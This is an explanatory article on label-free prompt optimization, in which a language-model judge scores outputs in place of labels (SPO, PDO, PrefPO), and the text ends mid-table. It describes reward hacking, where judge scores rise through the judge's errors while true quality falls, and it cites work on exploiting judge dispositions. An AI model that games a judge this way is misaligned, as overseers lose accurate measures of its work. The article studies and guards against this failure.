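# Optimizing prompts with a language model's judgments as the reward

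## The optimization loop and what replaces ground truth

Automatic prompt optimization uses software to improve the written instructions given to a language model. For example, a company that summarizes customer-support tickets with a language model sends the same few sentences of instructions with every ticket, and their wording affects how good the summaries are. People usually settle the wording by trial and error. An automatic method does this in a loop. It produces a new version, tries it on some tickets, compares the results with those of the old version, and keeps the better one.

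Comparing versions of the prompt is the hard part. Early methods counted correct answers, which requires inputs with known correct answers. Support tickets don't come with correct summaries, so a group of methods published from 2025 onwards has a second language model compare the versions and uses its verdict as the reward to maximize.

### Three roles and one round

The *instruction* (or *prompt*) is the reusable text that accompanies every input, and it is the only thing the loop changes. The *task model* follows the instruction to produce outputs. The *optimizer* writes new versions of the instruction, and the *judge* supplies the reward by scoring or comparing outputs. A single model can serve as task model, optimizer, and judge if it receives a different text for each role.

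Suppose the first instruction for the tickets is "Summarize this support ticket in two sentences." This is the *incumbent*, the best instruction kept so far. The task model applies it to three tickets. The optimizer receives the incumbent and the three summaries, none of which mentions what the customer has already tried, and writes a *candidate*: "Summarize this support ticket in two sentences. Name the product, the fault and any fix the customer has attempted." The task model summarizes the same three tickets again under the candidate. The judge then receives the old and new summaries and a short description of what a good summary does, and picks the better set. If it picks the new set, the candidate becomes the incumbent; otherwise the candidate is discarded. That is one *round*, and the next round starts from the current incumbent.

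Nobody in this example wrote a reference summary. A *label* is a known correct answer or a human verdict for an input, and optimization is *label-free* when the judge receives no labels. People still describe what a good output is, and the rest of the standard comes from what the judge model learned in training.

A judge can give a *pointwise score*, which grades one output alone, or a *pairwise comparison*, which chooses between two outputs for the same input. Either may come with a *critique*, a written explanation of what is wrong with an output. Some papers call the critique a textual gradient because it points towards an improvement, much as a gradient does in numerical optimization.

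### Judge reward and true quality

Let $p$ be an instruction, $x$ an input drawn from the stream $D$ of inputs that the system will meet, and $\pi_p(\cdot \mid x)$ the distribution of outputs $y$ that the task model produces for $x$ under $p$. Let $R(x,y)$ be how good an output is by the standard people care about. The quantity worth maximizing is the average of $R$, the *true quality* of the instruction:

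$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_p(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

A label-free loop has no access to $R$. It maximizes the *judge reward*, which has the same form but puts the judge's assessment $\hat{R}$ in place of $R$:

$$\hat{J}(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_p(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\hat{R}(x,y)]$$

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, sets up the two objectives in this way and defines the gap between them as

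$$g(p) = \hat{J}(p) - J(p)$$

The subtraction makes sense only if both rewards are on the same scale. Wahi also cautions that $R$ is an idealization. In practice, expert review or independently written tests approximate it, and those have errors too.

A large gap need not do any harm. If the judge adds the same bonus $c$ to every output, so that $\hat{R} = R + c$, it still ranks outputs exactly as $R$ would. Trouble starts when the gap differs from one instruction to another. For a candidate $p'$ and an incumbent $p$, rearranging the definition gives

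$$J(p') - J(p) = [\hat{J}(p') - \hat{J}(p)] - [g(p') - g(p)]$$

The true improvement is the improvement in judge reward minus the growth of the gap. Suppose a candidate for the ticket summaries raises the judge reward from 0.70 to 0.80 because the new summaries read more smoothly. The support agents would rate the old summaries 0.65 and the new ones 0.62, because they can no longer find the error code. The gap has grown from 0.05 to 0.18, and the loop accepts a worse instruction. Raising the judge reward by exploiting the judge's errors, without raising true quality, is called *reward hacking*.

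The same definitions apply when a judge only makes pairwise comparisons and never produces a score. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) treats the judge's preference between two instructions as a probability, estimated from the share of inputs on which the judge picks one instruction's output over the other's. A candidate's win rate against the incumbent can then serve as its judge reward, and the win rate that well-informed people would have given it as its true quality. An instruction ties with itself, so the incumbent's judge reward and true quality are both one half, and the candidate's gap is the judge's error in that comparison.

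The loop does not measure the gap between the judge's scores and true task performance. Estimating it takes outside evidence, such as human ratings on a *held-out set*, meaning inputs that the optimizer never receives and that are used only to check results. Wu and colleagues list as one limitation that their method optimizes the judge's notion of quality rather than the true task metric, and so may favor styles that suit the judge.

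### Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization, line by line

*Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a short loop called SPO. It needs a starting instruction, a few lines of written requirements, and some questions without answers. The full loop runs as follows.

1. Take a simple starting instruction, such as a request to think step by step plus a note on the answer format, and draw three questions from the dataset.
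2. Make the starting instruction the incumbent.
3. Run the task model on the three questions under the incumbent and store its answers.
4. Give the optimizer the incumbent and the stored answers. It returns an analysis of the answers' drawbacks, a one-sentence summary of the change it proposes, and a complete new instruction, which must differ from the old one.
5. Run the task model on the three questions under this candidate.
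6. Give the judge the requirements and both sets of answers, marked A and B, and ask which better meets the requirements. Do this four times with the order randomized, because judges tend to favor an answer for its position.
7. If the candidate wins, it replaces the incumbent and its answers replace the stored ones. If it loses, drop it.
8. Go back to step 4. After ten rounds, return the incumbent.

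Xiang and colleagues report that each round takes eight model calls. This matches one optimizer call, three task-model calls and four judge calls, if each judge call covers the answers to all three questions. They also note that extra questions lengthen the judge's context, which is consistent with this reading.

The count also depends on the questions staying the same. The pseudocode draws them once, before the loop, but the description of the experiments has three questions drawn at random for each round. With fresh questions, the stored answers can't be reused, so the task model has to run the incumbent again, which would bring the total to eleven. Fixed questions require fewer calls, but fresh ones make it harder for an instruction to survive by suiting three particular inputs, so anyone building on SPO should choose between them deliberately.

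In the main experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the optimizer, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was both the task model and the judge. Optimizing for one dataset cost about 15 US cents, and the resulting instructions did about as well on benchmarks as those from methods that used labels.

The judge in SPO receives answers but not the instructions that produced them, so an instruction that asks for careful reasoning gets no credit unless that reasoning shows in the answers. The optimizer never receives the judge's analysis. The judge's verdict affects it only by determining which instruction it rewrites next.

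Xiang and colleagues concede that randomizing the order does not remove all of the judge's biases. They argue that the remaining bias leaves the overall trend intact because the verdict is only a reference for the next round, while the optimizer's own understanding of the task guides the changes. This argument is hard to accept because the verdict alone decides what survives step 7, so a consistent bias has ten chances to affect the result.

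They also published the log of one run, on a puzzle where the solver must work out from a list of moves (seven steps left, two steps backward and so on) whether the walker ends up back at the start. GPT-4o-mini filled all three roles. The judge rejected the first three candidates, which stayed close to the starting instruction, and accepted all the others except the seventh and ninth. The instruction grew from two sentences to a paragraph that tells the task model to define an initial position, update it after every move, and check whether the final position matches the first. The judge was still accepting changes when the run ended at its limit of ten rounds.

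The written requirements for that puzzle were a final answer in a set format and an instruction that adapts to all the current types of question. They did not include correctness, and the sample answers in the configuration file were placeholders that showed only the format. An answer could therefore lose a comparison for being wrong only if the judge, GPT-4o-mini, recognized the mistake unaided.

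### How the labels dropped out

SPO grew out of methods that score instructions against labels. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which treats the instruction as a program and searches a pool of model-written candidates for the one that maximizes a chosen score. Two methods from 2023 developed the idea. In OPRO, a model writes new instructions each round, guided by the scores of earlier ones. In ProTeGi, a model critiques the task model's errors and revises the instruction to address them. Scoring could require many labels. When Xiang and colleagues ran OPRO for comparison, it produced ten candidates in each of ten rounds and scored them on the complete training set.

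Some methods fall partway between these and SPO. TextGrad (2024) relies on a language model's critiques. Xiang and colleagues nevertheless class it with the methods that check outputs against known answers, while Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, say it reduces the dependence on labels. A 2024 method by Lin and colleagues asked people to choose between the results of two instructions, so nobody had to write a correct answer.

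In Wu and colleagues' Prompt Duel Optimizer (PDO), a judge makes the choices instead of people. PDO keeps a pool of instructions, rather than a single incumbent as SPO does, and looks for the *Copeland winner*, the candidate that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons. PrefPO also keeps a pool. In each round, it draws two instructions, the judge compares their outputs and writes a critique, and the optimizer rewrites the loser.

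Singhal and colleagues draw a parallel with model training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's choices between outputs, came first. In later variants, another model makes the choices according to written principles.

"Label-free" sometimes describes only part of a procedure. In one set of experiments, Wu and colleagues searched without labels, then used labelled data to pick the final instruction from all those the search produced. They report these results separately from the fully label-free ones, and the two sets should not be mixed. *PromptOps* (2026), a paper on keeping the prompts of judge models up to date, points out that even PDO's label-free signal depends on the quality of the evaluating model. The same is true of SPO, and of PrefPO when it runs without labels.

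### A text that stays in use

A judge's verdicts can also drive other kinds of optimization, and results from one kind may not apply to another. Wahi classifies them by what they change. Training changes the model's weights, which can be inspected in principle but are hard to interpret. Selection does not change the weights. Instead, the model writes several outputs for each input and a scorer picks the best, so the procedure must be repeated for every new input. Prompt optimization changes a persistent text. Once the loop ends, the task model can use the new instruction without the optimizer or the judge.

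Optimizing a shared prompt also differs from refining a single answer, where a model can criticize and rewrite its own reply several times within one conversation. Misguided criticism there harms only that reply, while a misguided line in a shared prompt affects every later input of the kind it covers. As Wahi notes, though, a team can store versions of a prompt, compare them and go back to an earlier one. Reading a prompt is still not enough to know its effects, since a one-line change can alter the task model's behavior a great deal and a long addition may hardly alter it.

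Mistral's tutorial *Automated Prompt Optimization* runs SPO for five rounds on a prompt that sorts applicants' job titles into research, engineering, business and founder. The deliberately rough original told the model to answer "OTHER" when in doubt and threatened penalties for answering outside the list. The optimized version drops the threats, adds a worked example, and tells the model to classify ambiguous titles by common industry standards, so that a data scientist counts as research and a data analyst as business.

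The new version of the prompt assigns an ambiguous job title to the most plausible category, whereas the old version assigned it to "OTHER". The run could not determine whether a recruiter would want this change, because the only requirement in the configuration was "The job title, categorized" and the fields for sample questions and answers were blank. The loop therefore had no real job titles to test on, and the ruling on data scientists can only have come from the optimizer's general knowledge. Mistral reports no accuracy figure for either version.

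## When a judge's verdicts can stand in for labels

Researchers use benchmarks with known answers to measure how much worse a loop does without labels. They hide the answers from the judge and the optimizer, run the loop, and then use the answers to score the final instruction. In tests of SPO, PDO and PrefPO, instructions optimized without labels scored on average about as well as those optimized with labels, or a few points worse. On a few tasks they scored more than ten points worse, and those tasks help show when a judge is good enough to replace labels.

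### The cost of leaving labels out

Xiang and colleagues compared SPO with five label-based methods on five benchmarks: graduate-level science questions, hard mathematics problems, fake-news detection, pronoun puzzles and the navigation puzzle described above. They tested every instruction on GPT-4o-mini and averaged each score over three runs. SPO's instructions averaged 66.9 across the benchmarks, and those from OPRO, the best label-based method, averaged 66.6. A plain request to think step by step averaged 63.8. Optimizing the instructions cost $4.51 per dataset with OPRO and $0.15 with SPO.

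SPO's lead of 0.3 points is too small to count as a win. Xiang and colleagues give no spread for the three runs, and some of the test sets have only 150 to 200 questions. SPO's reported average also doesn't match its five printed scores, which average 67.2. With GPT-4o as the optimizer instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SPO's average fell to 66.3. The result is best read as a tie at about a thirtieth of the cost. Much of that saving comes from running each candidate on three questions instead of a whole training set, which a label-based method could also try.

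Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached 69.3 on the same benchmarks without labels in *UPA*. Their method grows a tree of instructions over 100 rounds, then runs a tournament among the best. They reran PDO, which scored 67.5, but copied the label-based scores from Xiang and colleagues. Those label-based methods date from 2022 to 2024, so neither comparison includes the strongest ones now available.

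Wu and colleagues tested PDO on 16 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of multi-step reasoning problems. They used Llama-3.3-70B for every role and averaged ten runs per task. On 13 of the 16 tasks, PDO scored higher than SPO, two standard reasoning prompts and no instruction. Its clearest wins were on Tracking-7, which involves following seven objects as people swap them (0.641 against 0.543 for the runner-up), and Web of Lies, a puzzle about who is telling the truth (0.942 against 0.861). On at least ten of the 13, however, its lead was smaller than the standard deviation of its own runs. Averaging ten runs can still reveal a lead of that size, but someone who runs the loop once can't count on getting it.

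None of the methods in that comparison used labels. Choosing the final instruction from the same pools with labels instead of the judge's verdicts raised accuracy from 0.598 to 0.712 on Geometric, where the model must name the shape that a string of drawing commands produces. On most other tasks, accuracy changed by less than four points, and on three of them the judge's choice was slightly better.

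Singhal and colleagues ran PrefPO for 15 rounds on nine BIG-Bench Hard tasks, with GPT-4o as the task model and GPT-5 as both judge and optimizer. During the search, the judge received the outputs for 50 training questions, with or without the correct answers. The table gives accuracy averaged over ten runs.

| Task | GPT-4o, unoptimized | PrefPO without labels | PrefPO with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
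| Disambiguation | 0.548 | 0.677 | 0.818 |
| Geometric Shapes | 0.644 | 0.807 | 0.915 |
| Movie Recommendation | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.859 |
| Mean of the other six tasks | 0.748 | 0.882 | 0.880 |
| Mean of all nine tasks | 0.713 | 0.839 | 0.875 |

The label-free runs kept nearly four fifths of the average improvement. The whole loss comes from three tasks, and on one, Movie Recommendation, the difference is within one standard deviation. Two recent label-based methods, MIPROv2 and GEPA, averaged 0.873 and 0.870. An existing prompt with three worked examples averaged 0.829 without optimization, so a user who can write a few good examples may do almost as well as the label-free loop.

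The label-free figures probably overstate how well the method works without labels. The judge received no reference answers, but Singhal and colleagues describe picking the final instruction for these tasks by its accuracy on a labelled validation set, and they leave selection without one to future work. Their experiment therefore measures only the performance lost by searching without labels. A loop with no labels at all also loses performance by making the final choice without them, which is the loss Wu and colleagues measure.

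### How often the judge picks the right answer

Wu and colleagues also measured the judge's accuracy directly, by counting how often it picked the correct answer on questions where two instructions had led to different answers. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Task | Llama-3.3-70B answering, no instruction | Llama-3.3-70B judging | Claude 4.5 Sonnet judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 0.434 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
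| Tracking-7 | 0.499 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Web of Lies | 0.766 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The weak result on Geometric matches the large loss there. Wu and colleagues also fixed a pool of 20 instructions and tracked the true rank of PDO's current top choice. PDO found the best instruction by the fourth round with a perfect judge. With Llama as the judge, its top choice reached about second place on Tracking-7 and between second and third on Web of Lies, but stayed around sixth to eighth on Geometric. Replacing Llama with Claude raised PDO's score above SPO's on Geometric.

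A short calculation shows how judge accuracy affects the result. Let $a'$ be the candidate's accuracy and $a$ the incumbent's. On a share $u$ of inputs only the candidate is right, and on a share $v$ only the incumbent is, so $a' - a = u - v$. Let $q$ be the judge's accuracy on those inputs, and suppose that it splits evenly when both answers are right or both are wrong. The candidate's win rate is then

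$$W = qu + (1-q)v + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-u-v) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (q - \tfrac{1}{2})(a' - a)$$

A candidate that is ten points more accurate than the incumbent wins 55% of comparisons under a perfect judge, 53.9% under a judge with $q = 0.89$, and 50.9% under one with $q = 0.59$. Any judge with $q$ above one half favors the more accurate candidate on average, but a weak judge needs far more comparisons to reveal the difference.

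That assumes an even split on the remaining inputs, which is optimistic. Suppose that both answers are equally right or wrong on 80% of inputs, and that the judge has a slight bias toward the incumbent's style and picks its answer on 52% of those inputs. This lowers the candidate's win rate by 1.6 points, to 52.3% under the more accurate judge and 49.3% under the weaker one. With the weaker judge, more comparisons would only make the loop more likely to make the wrong choice.

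The judge's accuracy depends partly on whether it makes the same mistakes as the task model. If it can check an answer only by solving the problem again, it will tend to approve errors it would have made itself, especially when one model fills both roles. This suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a judge can replace labels where it recognizes a good output more reliably than the task model produces one. That can happen because checking is easier than solving, or because the judge is the stronger model.

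Tracking-7 fits the first case. Llama answers only half of the questions correctly, but it usually identifies the right answer when given two to choose from. Geometric fits the second, since Llama could barely tell right answers from wrong ones there and Claude could. Accuracy at answering and accuracy at choosing between two answers are not on the same scale, because a guess between two answers succeeds far more often than a guess among seven. So the rule helps predict where trouble is likely, but it can't replace a measurement.

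An improvement over the starting instruction doesn't replace measuring the judge's accuracy. On Geometric, PDO raised accuracy from 0.434 to 0.598 with a judge whose accuracy was close to chance. Peng and colleagues observed in their experiments that most rewritten instructions easily beat a naive starting prompt. When the starting prompt is naive, even optimizing with a poor judge will usually produce a better one.

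### When the labels define the task

The judge's ability less easily explains the results on the Disambiguation task, which asks which person a pronoun refers to or whether the sentence is ambiguous. Without examples, GPT-5 scores 0.720 on the task and GPT-4o scores 0.548. Yet when Singhal and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a judge without labels, it picked the more accurate instruction only 42% to 54% of the time, even with ties counted as correct. Given 50 labelled examples, it did so 90% of the time.

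Singhal and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of inferring correctness from outputs alone. The scores suggest that unfamiliarity with the benchmark's labeling conventions also contributes. A prompt with three worked examples raised GPT-4o to 0.856, well above the stronger GPT-5's score without examples. Three examples can't teach a model much about English pronouns, but they can show how this benchmark distinguishes a likely reading from an ambiguous one. On Geometric Shapes, worked examples raised GPT-4o only from 0.644 to 0.676, which suggests that the problem there is the reasoning itself.

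A stronger judge may not help when labels record a convention, because a convention is somebody's decision, like the recruiter's choice of categories in Mistral's job-title example. Someone has to write that decision into the judge's description of a good output or supply it through labels.

Disambiguation also shows that the final score can rise even when the judge is failing. In the label-free tests, the average rewrite lowered accuracy by about three to five points, yet the main label-free runs finished at 0.677, up from 0.548. The gain probably came from the starting pool, which already included a request to think step by step, and from using labelled validation questions to choose the final prompt.

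A model's own score on a task also doesn't show how well it will judge. GPT-5 scored higher on Geometric Shapes (0.820) than on Causal Judgment (0.706), yet removing the labels lowered PrefPO's score by 11 points on Geometric Shapes and did not lower it on Causal Judgment.

### Newer models and open-ended outputs

GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 all date from 2024. Peng and colleagues come closest to updating the evidence. They tested instructions optimized with GPT-4o-mini as the task model, unchanged, on GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2. On GPT-5, the instructions from SPO, PDO and UPA averaged 90.4, 90.7 and 91.4. On GPT-4o-mini, the scores had ranged from 66.3 to 69.3, so the choice of method mattered less on GPT-5.

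That experiment tests whether instructions transfer; it doesn't run the loop on a newer model. Those three models also date from 2025, and none of the studies discussed here ran a label-free loop on a task model released in 2026. Stronger judges should reduce the loss on tasks like Geometric, where the answer is hard to check. There is less reason to expect an improvement on tasks where the labels record a convention.

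People most need label-free optimization for open-ended tasks, such as the ticket summaries, but the evidence there is weaker because another model usually scores the results. Xiang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare outputs on writing, role-play and humanities questions. Wu and colleagues used Llama both to guide the prompt search and to give the final scores on web-search questions, though it received reference answers for the scoring.

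Wu and colleagues checked whether this arrangement had favored PDO. They had four other models rescore outputs from ten PDO and ten SPO instructions on one type of question, and PDO still scored 0.09 to 0.20 points higher on a five-point scale. Ten people then compared PDO and SPO outputs for 20 questions on which Llama's scores differed, and on average 87% of them preferred the output that Llama had scored higher. These checks make it less likely that PDO's lead over SPO is an artifact of one judge. They don't show how either method would compare with optimization on human labels.

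*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) gives results for somewhat newer task models from the gpt-oss and Qwen3 families. Optimizing prompts against a single judge raised scores on 2,541 legal questions by 2.8 to 6.7 points. The same judge also scored the test, so these are gains in judge reward, and the gain in true quality could be smaller. There is little evidence on tasks that take many steps. *Self-Supervised Skill Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have evaluated label-free prompt optimizers mainly on single responses.

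### Testing the judge before the run

If a judge is unreliable, revising the prompt by eye instead is also risky. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) asked 20 people to improve a prompt for rating the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale, with no correct labels to guide them. After four or more revisions, only nine had improved the prompt's accuracy, measured against labels that each participant assigned at the end. DSPy, an automatic optimizer that learns from labels, also had limited success with the few labels the participants had produced. He and colleagues recommend starting with at least a small labelled set.

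A labelled set too small for optimizing prompts can still be large enough to test a judge. Wu and colleagues tested a judge on pairs of instructions whose accuracy they already knew. PDO did best on tasks where the judge consistently picked the more accurate instruction, and worse where its choices were inconsistent, as on Geometric. For a new task, 50 to 100 labelled pairs of outputs are enough for a first check of the judge.

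1. Set aside at least 100 inputs that the optimizer will never receive. Run the task model on them under two instructions that differ in a realistic way, such as the current instruction and a rewrite by the optimizer.
2. Ask someone who knows the task to choose the better output in each pair, without telling them which instruction produced it. Continue until there are 50 to 100 pairs with a clear winner, and keep the ties separately. For tasks with correct answers, pair a right answer with a wrong one. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used this approach on 200 mathematics questions to choose judges for training a small model.
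3. Have a second person label 20 or 30 of the same pairs. If the two people often disagree, the description of a good output is probably too vague for a judge as well.
4. Run the judge on every pair, using the model, wording and settings planned for the loop. Present each pair in both orders.
5. Calculate how often the judge agrees with the human choice. A judge that guesses has only about a one-in-forty chance of scoring above 0.64 on 50 pairs, or above 0.60 on 100. Llama's 0.59 on Geometric would therefore look like guessing in a test of this size.
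6. Check the ties. The judge should choose each instruction's outputs about equally often, and a clear lean towards one of them suggests a preference that has nothing to do with quality.
7. Read the pairs that the judge got wrong. If the errors share a cause, such as an unstated rule about ambiguous cases, add the rule to the judge's description and test again on fresh pairs. If they have no common cause, try a stronger judge.

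The published results give a rough idea of what score to look for. PDO worked well with judges that scored 0.85 or above and poorly with one that scored 0.59. PrefPO also worked well without labels on tasks with explicit requirements, such as a word limit, where its judge scored 0.82 on a slightly more lenient measure. These studies offer little guidance for scores between about 0.6 and 0.8. A cautious builder with a judge in that range could use it to guide the search but choose the final instruction with human labels, a step that recovered 11 points on Geometric.

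## Choosing the judge and the form of its verdict

A test of a judge applies only to the model, prompt wording and answer format tested, because changing any of them can change how often the judge picks the better output. It makes sense to settle all three before running the test, and to repeat the test after any later change.

### Scores or comparisons

Wu and colleagues compared pointwise scores with pairwise comparisons on four types of web-search question. For each type, they used both methods to select a winner from the same fixed pool of 50 instructions. In the pointwise method, the judge graded each output from 1 to 5 without a reference answer, and the instruction with the highest average won. In the pairwise method, the judge chose between two outputs, as it does in PDO. They repeated the test with a second judge model, for a total of eight cases. In seven of them, the pairwise method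 selected the instruction that scored higher on the test questions. A language model also assigned those test scores, but it had reference answers.

The usual explanation is calibration, which here means applying the same standard to every output. A pointwise judge scores each output on its own. Constant generosity does no harm, as noted earlier, but the judge may be generous in one call and strict in the next. A coarse scale also hides small differences. If a 4 covers everything from good to very good, a candidate prompt that turns good summaries into very good ones gets no higher score. A pairwise judge sees both outputs and only has to decide which is better, so it can detect differences much smaller than one point on the scale.

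Small judges may benefit most from giving pairwise verdicts. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) compared judges of several sizes on reasoning traces, using the verdicts of a much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the standard. Small judges did little better than guessing when they gave pointwise verdicts, while pairwise verdicts stayed reliable across all the judges. The paper is about training models, but the judging task is similar.

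Pairwise comparisons discard the size of a difference. Suppose a candidate prompt makes seven of ten ticket summaries slightly smoother, raising the value of each to support agents by 0.05, but drops the error code from the other three, lowering the value of each by 0.40. Average quality falls by 0.085, yet even a perfect pairwise judge gives the candidate a 70% win rate. A comparison also can't show that both outputs are unacceptable.

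A judge asked only which output is better can also miss a specific fault. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had models improve responses with and without access to users' feedback. The versions written without feedback fixed fewer of the problems in question, but the pairwise judge preferred them in most settings. A team that already knows which problem it wants to fix should ask the judge about that problem directly.

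Pointwise scores remain useful where an absolute level matters, as in grading against a rubric or giving feedback to students (*RealMath-Eval*, 2026). They are also useful when there is no second output to compare, such as when a judge has to approve each step of a process as it happens. Comparisons can still help train a judge that only gives scores. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), training a step-by-step judge on pairs built from its own pointwise examples raised its macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight, by 2.5 points to 90.4.

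A builder who needs scores can also make them finer. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) takes the probability $p(i)$ that the judge model assigns to each grade $i$ and uses the expected grade:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{5} i \cdot p(i)$$

If a judge assigns a probability of 0.9 to a grade of 4 and 0.1 to a grade of 5, the expected grade is 4.1. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the expected grade is 4.4. The most likely grade is 4 in both cases, so the difference would be lost in the ordinary score. Computing the expected grade requires access to the judge's token probabilities, which not every provider offers.

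Pairwise comparison is the better default when a loop tests one candidate prompt against the current one, and it takes no more judge calls than scoring both outputs. A pointwise check can then enforce a minimum standard, for example by rejecting any candidate whose summaries sometimes get the lowest grade. Comparing every pair in a larger pool takes many more judge calls, since 50 instructions form 1,225 pairs.

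### What the judge receives

PrefPO's judge, like SPO's, sees the outputs and the criteria but not the instructions. Singhal and colleagues withheld the instructions so that the judge would assess each one by its outputs rather than its stated purpose. PDO also withholds the instructions from its judge.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop in which one model graded proposed prompt changes by reading their text. Over roughly fifty rounds, six of the changes it approved lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Hiding the instructions from the judge removes this problem, but an instruction can still influence the judge indirectly by making the task model fill its outputs with keywords that the judge rewards.

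The judge needs the input and any source material. For web-search questions, PDO's judge receives the passages that the answer should be based on. A judge of ticket summaries needs the ticket, because without it the judge can't detect that a summary left out the error code.

The methods differ in how many outputs they give the judge in one call. PDO's judge compares two outputs for a single input, SPO's compares answers to three questions, and PrefPO's receives answers to as many as 50. When Xiang and colleagues increased the number of questions on the navigation puzzle, performance rose at first, then leveled off or fell, which they attribute partly to the judge's longer context. More outputs also don't help if the judge can't recognize a right answer. On the pronoun task, PrefPO's label-free judge did no better with 50 questions than with five.

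In PDO, the question put to the judge depends on the task model's outputs. On multiple-choice tasks, the model gives its reasoning and an answer under each of the two instructions being compared. If the answers differ, the judge decides which is correct. If they match, the judge compares the reasoning instead, on the theory that sound reasoning will succeed more often on other questions. Wu and colleagues tested both judge prompts on pairs of instructions with known accuracy. For most tasks, they found strong evidence that the judge favored the better instruction when only that instruction's answer was right. The evidence was moderate when both answers were right and the judge could compare only the reasoning.

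One of their examples suggests why verdicts on reasoning are weaker. Two instructions for the Web of Lies puzzle led to the same correct answer, and the judge chose one because its reasoning was more concise and easier to follow. That instruction was also more accurate, at 1.000 against 0.852, but concise reasoning is poor evidence of accuracy.

Wu and colleagues therefore tried giving these verdicts less weight. Normally a win adds 1 to the winner's count and nothing to the loser's. In their version, a verdict on reasoning adds $0.5+\gamma$ to the winner's count and $0.5-\gamma$ to the loser's. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the winner gets 0.7 and the loser 0.3. Across six tasks, PDO generally found better instructions sooner with this setting than with full weight. The same weighting would suit any loop that mixes reliable and doubtful verdicts.

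If the judge also writes critiques, asking about one criterion at a time can make them more specific and so more useful to the optimizer. *When Gradients Collide* (2026) studied critiques used to improve the prompts of judges that grade summaries on several criteria. Combining the criteria in a single critique lowered its average specificity rating from 8.78 to 4.25.

### The order of the outputs and of the verdict

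Putting the outputs in random order offsets position bias without removing it. Suppose a judge picks the candidate's output with probability $w+b$ when it comes first and $w-b$ when it comes second. Drawing the order at random gives an average of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w+b) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-b) = w$$

so the position no longer favors either instruction in the long run. It still adds noise. A judge that always picks the first output becomes a coin toss when the order is random.

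Random order also works less well over a few judgments. SPO uses four per round. If it draws each order independently, the candidate has the same position in all four in about one round in eight. Presenting each order twice avoids this and takes the same number of judgments. It also shows whether the judge's choice changes with the order, in which case the loop can count that pair as a tie. The judge can also report a tie itself. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a study of choosing the best of several outputs, the pairwise judge could answer A, B or tie, and had to rate its confidence.

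Some position bias can remain with pointwise scoring. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports it in judges that grade with a rubric. A simple check is to reverse the order of the grades in the rubric and see whether the scores change.

The order of the parts of a verdict also matters. Wahi spent six rounds trying to improve a judge that rated the quality of code in 54 directories from 1 to 5. The judge was too lenient. One service never released the memory it allocated and would eventually have crashed, but the judge gave it 4 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. The table shows how often the judge matched the reference score exactly, and the average size of its errors.

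| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 of 54 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on the score for memory leaks in backend code | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 of 54 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on the score for a similar fault in interface code | 23 of 54 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
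| 6 | Rationale before the score | 28 of 54 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric brought no improvement. The sixth round changed only the output format, so that the judge wrote its rationale before its score, and exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi's explanation is that a language model writes from left to right, so a rationale written after the score can only justify it.

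The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Each round was run only once, and round 6 improved on round 5 by a net five directories and on the original rubric by three. Even if round 6 changed only five results from round 5 and improved all of them, a change with no real effect would move all five in the same direction about one time in sixteen. The smaller average error also supports an improvement, but Wahi tested only one family of models and names replication on another as the most valuable next step.

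The reference scores are also a weak standard. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories. The scores for the other 39 came from a model tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average, so most of the table measures agreement between two models.

Wahi also reports 80% agreement on the 15 directories used for tuning, against 51.9% for the same prompt on all 54. If those 15 are among the 54, as the description of the labels implies, the judge matched about 12 of them and only 16 of the remaining 39, or 41%. Wahi treats the drop as overfitting to the tuning set. Part of the drop could also come from the change of standard, because people scored the first group and a model scored the second. Agreement on the examples used to adjust a judge is weak evidence of its accuracy elsewhere, including when a team recalibrates the judge after deployment.

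Putting the rationale before the verdict is still worth doing, since it takes almost no effort. PDO's judge prompts already do this, while PrefPO's put the preferred version first and the feedback second. PrefPO's usual judge, GPT-5, reasons before it writes an answer, so the order probably matters less than for a model that answers immediately.

### A stronger judge or a cheaper one

Xiang and colleagues tried three judges on the navigation puzzle, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the optimizer and three different task models.

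| Task model | No optimization | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Llama 3 70B as judge | GPT-4o-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.3 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.7 | 86.8 | 94.2 | 90.7 |
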